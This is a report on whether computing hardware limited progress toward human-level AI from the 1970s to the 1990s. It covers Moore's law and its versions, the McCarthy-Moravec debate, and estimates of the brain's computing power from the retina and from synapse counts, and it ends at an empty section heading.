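# Hardware barriers to strong AI from the 1990s to 2026: physical limits, engineering problems and the extrapolation of Moore's law

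## What strong AI, computing power and Moore's law mean

In this report, strong AI means a machine that matches the full range of human intellectual ability. Nobody had built one in the 1990s, and a common explanation was that computers were too slow. The fastest performed about a trillion operations a second, far below most estimates for the human brain. But chips had been improving roughly exponentially for three decades, a trend known as Moore's law, and several researchers extrapolated it to predict the year computers would catch up with the brain. Sceptics replied that chips would stop improving, that the brain did far more computing than the forecasters assumed, or that AI lacked the right algorithm and faster computers wouldn't provide it. People still make all three arguments in 2026, although computers are now much faster.

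Most of the terms in the dispute have more than one meaning, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

### Two senses of "strong AI"

The phrase "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which contrasted two views of what a computer can contribute to the study of the mind. In weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for testing theories. In strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the example of a chess computer, which would really be playing intelligently according to strong AI, whereas weak AI allows only that it simulates the ability.

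Searle thought strong AI in his sense was false. He imagined himself in a room, knowing no Chinese, matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by following rules written in English. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them, and he concluded that a computer running the same rules understands nothing either. The argument doesn't depend on speed, because a computer a billion times faster would still be following the same rules. Searle did think that machines could think, since he counted brains as machines, but he thought they needed the brain's "causal powers", which more operations per second would not provide.

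So a machine could do research, argue a case and run a company as well as any person, and Searle's objection would still apply. The forecasters of the 1990s were asking about performance. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he left open whether it would be conscious. Strong AI, as used here, is the human-level version of the same idea. It requires ability across the board, so a machine that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

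### Ops, MIPS and FLOPS

Computing power is the rate at which a computer performs operations, which are elementary steps such as adding two numbers. "Ops" means operations per second. MIPS means millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command in the processor's own code. FLOPS means floating-point operations per second. Floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers that have a fractional part and an exponent, which most scientific programs need. FLOP without the S is a total number of operations, not a rate. If one instruction counts as one operation, a teraops (a trillion operations per second) equals a million MIPS.

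*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) gives several reasons why units of computing power convert badly. One instruction may handle a single bit or a thousand bits, and a million of either per second gives the same MIPS rating. Clock speed, the number of ticks per second that pace a processor, is also a poor measure, because the work done per tick varies. The Intel 8088, an early personal-computer chip, needed about twelve ticks for an average instruction, while processors in 2002 could complete three or more instructions in one tick. A processor also has to wait for memory and other parts of the computer, over connections that Tuomi put at about ten times slower than those inside the chip. The industry tried to get round these problems with standard sets of test programs, but manufacturers tuned their compilers (the software that translates a program into the processor's code)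 to the tests, and some of the tests ended up measuring the skill of the compiler writers.

A specialised machine can have two correct but very different ratings of computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had chips that did nothing except chess. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, these chips worked out chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, while the general-purpose part of the same machine managed about a thousand MIPS. The two ratings differ by a factor of 3,000. Moravec's convention was to rate computers and animals by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate their behaviour. He estimated that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one specialised for the task.

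It seems safest to read any conversion between these units as good to about an order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten.

### The machines of 1997

Bostrom gave 1.5 teraops as the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997. The US government had ordered a $94 million, 3-teraops machine for its nuclear weapons programme, and Bostrom took the price as a sign that money alone could not buy much more speed in the short term.

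By Moravec's figures, a personal computer offered 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. The computers that AI researchers were using had reached several hundred MIPS by then. A project that Bostrom mentions provides a rough check on these numbers. Its organisers hoped to get 10 teraops over the Internet from the idle computers of a hundred thousand volunteers, or 100 MIPS each. The largest supercomputer was therefore roughly five to fifteen thousand times faster than a good desktop machine, so a prediction that "computers" will match the brain by some year depends heavily on which of the two the forecaster has in mind.

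### What Moore predicted

Both the supercomputer and the desktop machine consisted mostly of transistors. A transistor is an electrical switch in which a small charge on a control electrode allows or blocks a current between two other contacts. Keyes (1992) noted in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics* that this charge can control 100 or 1,000 times more charge. Smaller transistors worked faster and used less energy because the distances were shorter and each switching moved less charge. Manufacturers could also fit more of them on a chip that cost about the same to produce.

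Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote the article behind the law. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) predicted how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a chip should hold for each component to cost as little as possible. If a chip holds only a few, the cost of the silicon and the package is divided among those few, but if it holds very many, defects spoil more of the chips, so the cost per component is lowest somewhere in between. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to stop for at least ten more years, which would bring it to about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He based this on little data, which the Computer History Museum's *1965* describes as a line through five points covering the years 1959 to 1964.

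Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, separated the causes of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The chips of 1975 were expected to hold about 65,000 times as many components as the single transistor of 1959. Moore attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to what he called device and circuit cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less space between components. Little space was left to save, so he expected only one more factor of four from cleverness. Further growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines, and he concluded that the doubling time might lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The arithmetic supports him fairly well, since growth of 640 times in sixteen years is a doubling about every 21 months.

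Moore's 1965 prediction was a little less successful than it looked. His example for 1975 was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack counts some 32,000 components on it, which means Moore was off by a factor of two. That is very good forecasting after ten doublings. Tuomi is more critical. He points out that Intel soon withdrew the chip and that its 8080 microprocessor of the same period had 4,500 transistors. He also points out that Moore had changed his measure without saying so, from the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1965 to the number on the most complex chip anyone could make in 1975.

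### Three laws under one name

The name stuck and the content kept moving. Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as a number of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. For forecasts about AI, three versions matter:

- the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals (Moore's own subject);
- the speed of a processor doubles at regular intervals;
- the computing power that a dollar buys doubles at regular intervals.

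According to Tuomi, the processor version became common at the start of the 1990s and the cost version spread during that decade, usually with a doubling time of 18 months. Moore denied giving that figure, saying "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He recalled that a colleague at Intel had got it by combining the two-year doubling of components with rising clock speeds. Tuomi doubts that this fully explains the figure, because it was already in wide use in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising only slowly.

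Each step from one version of Moore's law to the next needs its own assumption. More components make a processor faster only if the smaller transistors also switch faster, which they did for a long time, and if designers find a use for the extra ones. Much of the later growth in transistor counts on Intel's processors came from memory that had moved onto the chip. A faster processor makes computing cheaper only if the rest of the machine keeps up with it and its price doesn't rise.

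Tuomi tested the versions of Moore's law against data and found that none of them fit well. Transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33, and about every 54 through the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. MIPS ratings took slightly more than three years to double. Studies available around 1990 found that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi converts this to a halving every 32 to 45 months, which looks like a mistake, since compounding gives 23 to 37 months. Both ranges are longer than 18 months.

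Moravec had a very different series. From about 150 computers built since 1900, he found that computing power per dollar doubled every two years up to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by 1997. The series differ partly because they measure different things. A quality-adjusted price index is meant to value whatever buyers pay for, including disks and memory, while Moravec was interested in calculating speed, which is closer to what a comparison with the brain needs. The choice of years also matters. The desktop prices that Tuomi cites fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989 but by 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999, and a fall of 41 percent a year halves the price in about 16 months. In 1997, recent prices therefore supported a forecast of rapid growth better than a longer average did.

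### Why the version matters to a forecast

Bostrom proposed to settle this ambiguity by defining Moore's law in terms of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because computing power might in future grow by means other than smaller transistors. A forecast of strong AI does need this definition, but the well-documented record of component counts is not direct evidence for the law in this form. The forecaster has to show separately that computing power per dollar has followed the same path and will stay on it.

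The doubling time does even more to the result. Suppose a forecaster in 1997 thinks that strong AI needs a thousand times the power then available, which is about ten doublings:

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Thousandfold growth from 1997 reached in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,000 times | 2007 |
| 18 months | about 100 times | 2012 |
| 2 years | 32 times | 2017 |
| 3 years | about 10 times | 2027 |

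Every doubling time in the table had some support. Moore used one year in 1965 and two in 1975, popular accounts used 18 months, and the semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap assumed three years for microprocessors in the near future. Tuomi calculates that over four decades, doubling every year rather than every three years makes a difference of about eight orders of magnitude.

Errors in estimating how much computing power is needed to match the brain shift the forecast date less. If the brain needs ten times more than the forecaster assumed, the date moves 3.3 doublings later, which is five years at 18 months per doubling. This is why people with very different estimates for the brain could still name dates within a couple of decades of each other, provided they agreed on the trend.

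### Physical limits, engineering limits and missing algorithms

All of this assumes that the trend continues for long enough and that the main obstacle to strong AI is a lack of computing speed. Objections to these assumptions fall into three groups, which require quite different evidence.

A physical limit follows from the laws of nature and applies to any computer, whatever it is made of. Bostrom's example is the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a given volume with a given energy can contain. Such a limit may be too remote to matter in the next fifty years, and the only way to find out is to calculate it.

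An engineering limit belongs to a particular material, device or manufacturing process. Keyes discussed several for silicon. As transistors shrink, the electric field inside them grows, until the thin layers that should hold back a voltage begin to leak or break down. The physics is well established, but he would not call such limits fundamental "because they depend on material parameters", and silicon carbide would allow much thinner layers. He added that the industry had put too much money and skill into silicon to change materials soon, so an engineering limit can last a long time even when a way round it is well known. Cost can also be an engineering limit. Bostrom put the price of a modern chip factory at over $2 billion, and thought that progress might slow once research spending levelled off.

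People often confuse physical limits with engineering limits. Bostrom wrote that then-current silicon technology would reach its "physical limit" in about 2007, but he meant an engineering limit, since he went on to say that computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits without breaking the trend. Moore had been more careful in 1965. He asked what prevented every chip on a wafer from working, found no barrier comparable to the thermodynamic ones that limit the yield of a chemical reaction, and concluded that only engineering effort was needed.

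The third objection is that nobody knows what program to run. If that is right, a computer as fast as the brain can arrive on schedule without producing strong AI. No trend predicts when the right algorithm will be discovered, so Bostrom, who was optimistic that it would be, had to make a separate argument based on neuroscience. But the speed required depends partly on the algorithm. A better algorithm can do the same work with fewer operations, so a shortage of ideas can be mistaken for a shortage of speed.

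## 1970–2000: did AI lack faster computers or better ideas?

In the 1970s, with the field already behind schedule, AI researchers began to argue over whether they needed faster computers or better ideas. According to Moravec, whom Open Philanthropy (2016) cites, John McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. After the decade passed without such a machine, McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", concluded that the field lacked ideas, while Moravec, his student at Stanford, concluded that it lacked fast enough computers.

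### McCarthy against Moravec

McCarthy held his view for the rest of his career. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If people outperformed computers at a task, or computers needed a great deal of computation to match them, he took it as proof that the programmers didn't understand how the task is done. He also said that most AI researchers were waiting for fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when strong AI would arrive. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy, his old adviser, had joked that the field still needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

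Moravec had come to the opposite view in the early 1970s, while trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. His PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, was far too slow to do this in real time. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated how much faster a computer would need to be. One simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness from every point of a million-point picture, took the PDP-10 at least 160 seconds. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program might not need every operation on every part of the picture. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain and how often they can switch, gave a factor of about a million.

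Moravec compared AI with early aviation. Flying with a weak engine is extremely hard, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. In the same way, fast computers would let researchers test rival methods by experiment. He even claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but were impractical on the computers of the time. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised 1978), he added that AI researchers had avoided the subject, partly because they feared that funders would think AI impractical.

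McCarthy replied within the month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), he called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false". He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. He also made the good practical objection that if Moravec knew how to do vision by brute force, he could run the program on a single picture and show everyone the result. By Moravec's own figures, a full analysis of one picture should take 160,000 seconds (just under two days) on the PDP-10, or about nine hours on the newer KL-10, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

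The objection is strong because a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. A lack of speed alone should only delay the right answers. But it is hard to develop a method when each trial takes two days, and vision research needs many trials. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reported that later programs for finding three-dimensional objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and that for much more elaborate experiments "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small". McCarthy had already conceded in 1976 that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power.

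The two men were also thinking of different tasks. McCarthy, who worked on logical reasoning, claimed that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence but only "perhaps" human-level vision. In *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000), Moravec found it plausible that existing hardware was enough for reasoning but "preposterous" that it was enough for sensing, since human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

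The essay also describes a trade-off between computing power and understanding. A programmer could copy the brain neuron by neuron, which would take enormous computing power but little understanding of what each circuit is for. Replacing large parts of the brain with efficient equivalents would allow a smaller computer, but somebody would first have to discover those equivalents. Moravec allowed that a sufficiently abstract program might give existing computers humanlike intelligence, although finding it might be superhumanly difficult. If he is right, faster computers and better ideas can partly replace each other, and what AI lacked was whichever would have been easier to get.

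### The 1-MIPS plateau

Moravec's historical evidence was that AI had never had the benefit of Moore's law. By his account in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs went on running at about 1 MIPS. Budgets per project shrank as fast as computers improved:

| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Approximate price | Power |
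|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | half a million dollars | just under 1 MIPS |
| early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The prices in the table imply that a dollar bought roughly 10,000 times more computing in 1990 than in 1960, so 100,000 seems high, but the plateau doesn't depend on the exact figure. In the late 1970s the largest scientific machines ran about 100 times faster than a PDP-10, but they cost around $10 million. AI laboratories couldn't afford them, and a growing number of research groups had to share the money. Moravec thought habit played a part too, because many researchers still believed that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

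Bostrom concluded that if AI stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because its computers had the power of an insect's brain, the stagnation is no evidence about what AI will do once computers are more powerful.

It changed around 1990, when researchers could no longer save money by buying something slower. The power available to a single AI program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998, and several long-standing problems began to yield. Moravec matched the results to the speeds:

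- In vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch (as some guided weapons do), and 100 MIPS to follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles did on long trips.
- In text reading, good programs for printed and typewritten text appeared at about 10 MIPS, with letter-shape detectors that programmers had built by hand. Programs that learned unusual typestyles from examples followed at about 100 MIPS.
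- In speech recognition, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II of 1992 understood any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuitry.

### Correlation or cause?

All of this fits Moravec's diagnosis, but the programs had changed along with the computers. Sphinx II relied on statistical tables learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. Carnegie Mellon had a new method, a large body of data and faster hardware at the same time, so the result doesn't reveal how much each contributed. Moravec argued that the method itself needed the speed. In his account, a programmer had to hand-craft every step at 1 MIPS, whereas at 100 MIPS a program could weigh many hypotheses using many adjustable numbers, which a learning procedure could set better than a person could. This is plausible,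 but testing it would require running the new programs on the old machines, and researchers ran such tests only later.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised a different objection, that Moravec's examples were biased towards fields where computing speed mattered. Moravec had taken them from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided precisely because they thought speed limited progress there. These researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with those.

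Hanson also asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest one that any AI researcher had, Moravec had to explain the Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors that some AI laboratories owned. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

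Moravec answered the point about firing researchers with a small model. If strong AI needs 100 million MIPS, 1,000 researchers have 100 MIPS each, and the price of computing halves every year, strong AI arrives in year 20. If the funder dismisses half the researchers and spends the savings on computers for the rest, it could arrive in year 19, and with only ten researchers in year 14. Moravec didn't believe the ten-researcher version, because ten people could not do enough trial and error, and luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model left out the most important part, namely how many trials AI needs and how their rate depends on people and machines. If adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

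Moravec conceded a good deal here, because if discoveries take many people many attempts, ideas are a separate bottleneck, even though faster computers make each attempt quicker. Wlodzislaw Duch, another contributor to the *Peer Commentary*, noted that "not much came out of" the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform. Moravec still maintained that computing power set the pace of progress under 1990s conditions, but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got vastly more of it. His evidence supports the claim about computing power for robots and speech, but not for AI in general.

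### What chess shows

Chess comes closest to a controlled test, because it escaped the plateau. Companies such as IBM, Control Data and Cray lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. When a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in 1977, it ran on a computer that, according to Moravec, was about 20 times faster than any used for chess before. Twenty years later Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. In Moravec's account, chess programs rose from terrible play to the world championship because of "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

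So performance did improve in a field that had the hardware, and sooner than some experts expected. The AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players. He admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that he had been wrong.

McCarthy thought the same machines supported his own view. McCarthy (1989) noted that Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had beaten a grandmaster with millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster used. To him this meant that the programmers had used computation to make up for something they didn't understand. He had hoped that chess would serve AI as the fruit fly serves genetics, but he complained that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them.

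McCarthy's best evidence was Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007, although computers were by then much faster than those of the 1990s. People divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how they interact. Chess programs made up for not doing this with more computation, but that did not work in Go. McCarthy admitted that programmers had put less effort into Go than into chess, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but it suggests that speed can replace understanding only in some games. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can search for moves without knowing anything else about the world, so success in chess was weak evidence that faster computers would bring strong AI.

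### The algorithmic barriers as researchers saw them

A search program with *b* choices at each of *d* steps may have to examine *b*^*d* sequences. Researchers call this rapid growth the combinatorial explosion. With ten choices per step, a computer that is a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead. If speed doubles every 18 months, that gain takes thirty years. The combinatorial explosion was a main criticism in the mathematician James Lighthill's survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, published with other scientists' comments as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill thought that AI's methods might work on small problems but would not scale to realistic ones.

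Moore's law cannot keep pace with exponential growth of this kind, but it may not have to. McCarthy pointed out that people often solve problems quickly even when every known general method takes exponential time. They can't do this for all such problems, so they must be exploiting features of particular ones. He said that nobody had identified those features precisely. Moravec argued that a designer who assembles a complicated thing in stages, from parts that already work, faces an exponential search only within each stage, so the total effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages. The product is less efficient than an ideal design and therefore needs more hardware. He believed that evolution had built animals this way.

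The main barrier for expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists, was a lack of knowledge. MYCIN, from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors did, but McCarthy explained that it had no concept of a patient, a hospital, death or events in time. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) described such systems as "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for. In Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the 1980s, a team spent more than a decade entering facts and rules of thumb by hand to try to supply the missing common sense. McCarthy called the result large but spotty, and Moravec objected that Cyc would know about the world only in words, with no visual, auditory or tactile understanding.

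Faster computers help programs that learn facts from data, but not people who type facts in by hand. Sphinx II had learned the sounds of English from recordings, without anyone writing them down as rules. If learning could extend from sounds to common sense, which nobody had shown by 2000, then the knowledge barrier was partly a shortage of computing power.

The obvious candidate for learning on that scale was the artificial neural network, a set of simple units whose connections change with training. It was usually trained by backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the connections, adjusting each to reduce the error. Bostrom reported that this worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that beyond that, training time rose dramatically with size. Backpropagation also needed a correct answer for every output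 neuron, which is seldom available in the real world.

Bostrom proposed copying the brain's own learning rules. One candidate was Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. It can learn without being given correct answers, and he thought it might scale better. It could not account for everything people learn, so he expected to need learning from reward as well, and perhaps other rules, but possibly no more than two or three in total. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could provide the experience to learn from.

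Bostrom's main worry was that evolution might have wired each mental ability separately, which would leave far too much to copy, but he cited evidence against this. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species. Bostrom inferred that most of its specialised structure comes from learning, and he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the basic principles by about 2012.

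The ferret experiments are good evidence that one general learning procedure can serve several senses, but much weaker evidence that anyone was close to knowing that procedure. Duch wrote in the *Peer Commentary* that researchers could simulate a few neurons accurately or many crudely, but that the crude ones could not do the same job. The fear about backpropagation proved misplaced, since the very large networks of the 2010s and 2020s still used it.

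### Searle, Penrose and Dreyfus

Some critics thought that both diagnoses missed the point, because no program could do what a mind does.

Searle's Chinese room argument applies to computers of any speed, so more hardware would not answer it. A common reply is that the man in the room is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head without knowing what any symbol meant. Searle left room for an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers, so McCarthy overstated his position when he summarised it as the view that a non-biological intelligent machine is an incoherent idea. Moravec took performance as the evidence for a mind, so a machine could satisfy him completely without persuading Searle.

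Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, expected computers to fall short in performance. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding cannot consist in following an algorithm. McCarthy answered that people can't guarantee to solve every problem in these areas of mathematics either. A mathematician also needs to know that the rules are consistent before calling the unprovable statement true, and people have no infallible way of knowing this about the rules of their own thinking. Penrose attributed the non-algorithmic part of understanding to quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, an idea Bostrom set aside as implausible. Paul Hughes suggested in the *Peer Commentary* that the tubes might add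 ordinary computation. That would raise estimates of the brain's power by at least two orders of magnitude, which faster computers could make up. If the tubes do something that no algorithm can, as Penrose held, a digital computer of any speed will fall short.

More hardware could answer at least part of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. His main target was the assumption that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that skilled people mostly see what a situation calls for, thanks to a body, a culture and long practice. A program that works from a list of facts needs further rules to decide which facts are relevant, and then rules for applying those rules. A faster computer would not solve that problem. But Moravec had a similar complaint about McCarthy and his followers, who he thought had skimmed off "the conscious surface of human thought"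 and ignored the unconscious skill beneath it. He proposed starting with robots that perceive and move, and letting them learn, which takes far more computing power than logic does. Such a robot would avoid Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules, but it would still have to acquire the understanding that people get from growing up among other people.

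## 1988–1998: estimates of the brain's computing power

Researchers needed an estimate of the brain's speed to judge how much faster computers had to become. They couldn't measure this directly, because a brain doesn't run instructions that anyone can count. Between 1988 and 1998 they tried three indirect methods. One compared a small part of the brain with a program that does the same job, another counted the signals passing between nerve cells, and a third calculated how many signals the brain's energy supply could support. The main estimates ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

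### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job. A human retina has about 100 million neurons (nerve cells) of five kinds. Those of one kind, the ganglion cells, send the results to the brain through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals how the light in one small patch of the image differs from place to place or from moment to moment, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images per second, each of a million points, and that a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The rest is multiplication:

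- One image takes a million detections at 100 instructions each, or 100 million instructions.
- Ten images per second take 1,000 MIPS, or 10^9 ops.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it needs 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops.

The last step is the weakest, and Moravec himself called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Even the factor of 100,000 is imprecise. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres has only 30,000 times the volume of a full square centimetre of tissue that thick, so his factor requires a retina of about a third of a square centimetre.

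Moravec's earlier estimate was ten times lower. In *The Universal Robot* he put it at ten trillion operations per second (10^13), equal to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. The figure came from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons. He scaled the later estimate by volume because, as he explained in 2004, neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the neuron counts in his 1998 paper don't reproduce the earlier figure. The paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the retina, which implies only 10^12 operations per second. He would have needed a trillion neurons to reach 10^13. With the 1998 numbers, scaling by volume gives an estimate 100 times as high as scaling by neuron count.

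The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who took part in the same peer commentary as Hanson, thought volume was the wrong measure for comparing the brain with the retina because the two tissues are built so differently. He counted neurons instead, which made the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this looks like a slip, since a smaller ratio than Moravec's makes the estimate for the brain smaller too. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons with the same energy and materials as one neuron twice the size, so it should have maximised computation per unit of volume. He suggested that a single neuron with 10,000 connections might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 connections each. This defence is reasonable, but much of the brain's volume consists of long fibres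 linking distant regions, and the retina has little of this wiring.

Nobody could show that the retina is typical of the brain. Sandberg pointed out that it is flat, highly optimised and very regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute more in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a comparable program for one. He thought 10^14 could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. He thought it could also be too low, because the retina has to be transparent and evolution may have found better designs in tissue without that constraint. Bostrom thought it was more likely to be too high, because detecting edges is a simpler and probably better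 optimised task than thinking.

The method's one major advantage is that it measures what the tissue achieves, so it should account for every process inside the cells that contributes to the result, even undiscovered ones. Moravec gave this answer to Hughes's suggestion about computation in microtubules. The answer holds only if detecting edges and motion is most of what the retina does. The biologist Paul Grobstein doubted this in *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans*, an online class discussion that began with a post by jrohwer. He objected that Moravec had taken one of the retina's many tasks and treated the computing power it requires as typical of the whole nervous system. Moravec had allowed that the retina might provide "results no one yet suspects", but he thought it unlikely.

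In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle assumed about 100 additions per ganglion cell, as Moravec did, but assumed they were repeated 100 times per second instead of ten. That gave him 10^10 operations per second for the retina. To estimate the whole brain, he multiplied this by 100 to 10,000, a wide range because his textbook put the number of neurons in the brain between 10^10 and 10^12. The result was 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

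Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second also assumes an extremely efficient program. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since a neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind software that reproduces the combined effect of a thousand neurons without simulating them individually. Without such software, the computer would have to be faster than his figure suggests. Bostrom pointed out that researchers might learn what each group of neurons does only by first simulating a whole brain in detail, in which case the efficient software would arrive after human-level AI.

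### Counting synapses

The synapse count starts from the brain's components. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Bostrom's estimate has four factors:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He gave the result as 10^17 ops and treated it as an upper bound, with Moravec's 10^14 at the other end of his range.

The product is a number of bits per second, and Bostrom gave no reason for treating one bit as one operation. This makes little practical difference. A simple artificial neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a running total. Counting those two operations per signal, instead of five bits, gives exactly 10^17 operations per second.

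The firing rate affects the estimate more than the number of synapses does. Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses, twice as many as Bostrom, but only 10 impulses per second, and got 10^16. In a later essay, *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg calculated that the brain's energy consumption limits neurons to an average of at most about three impulses per second. At that rate, Bostrom's estimate falls from 2.5 × 10^17 to about 8 × 10^15.

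Sandberg's own 1998 estimate used larger units, columns of about 100 neurons that act together. He took the 30 billion neurons of the cortex to form 10^8 columns and assumed that each connects to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 impulses per second and one instruction per impulse, the cortex needs 10^16 ops. The estimate is very sensitive to rounding. Thirty billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8, and because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the unrounded figure would be nine times higher.

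All these calculations assume that every signal does useful work. Bostrom doubted this, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. If a thousand neurons carry the same message, a computer with reliable parts may need to send it only once. He concluded that the true figure could hardly be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower. Moravec went further and said that what matters is the final result, "not the fuss in doing it", so counting switching events wasn't a very useful way to measure computation.

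### Dividing up the brain's energy

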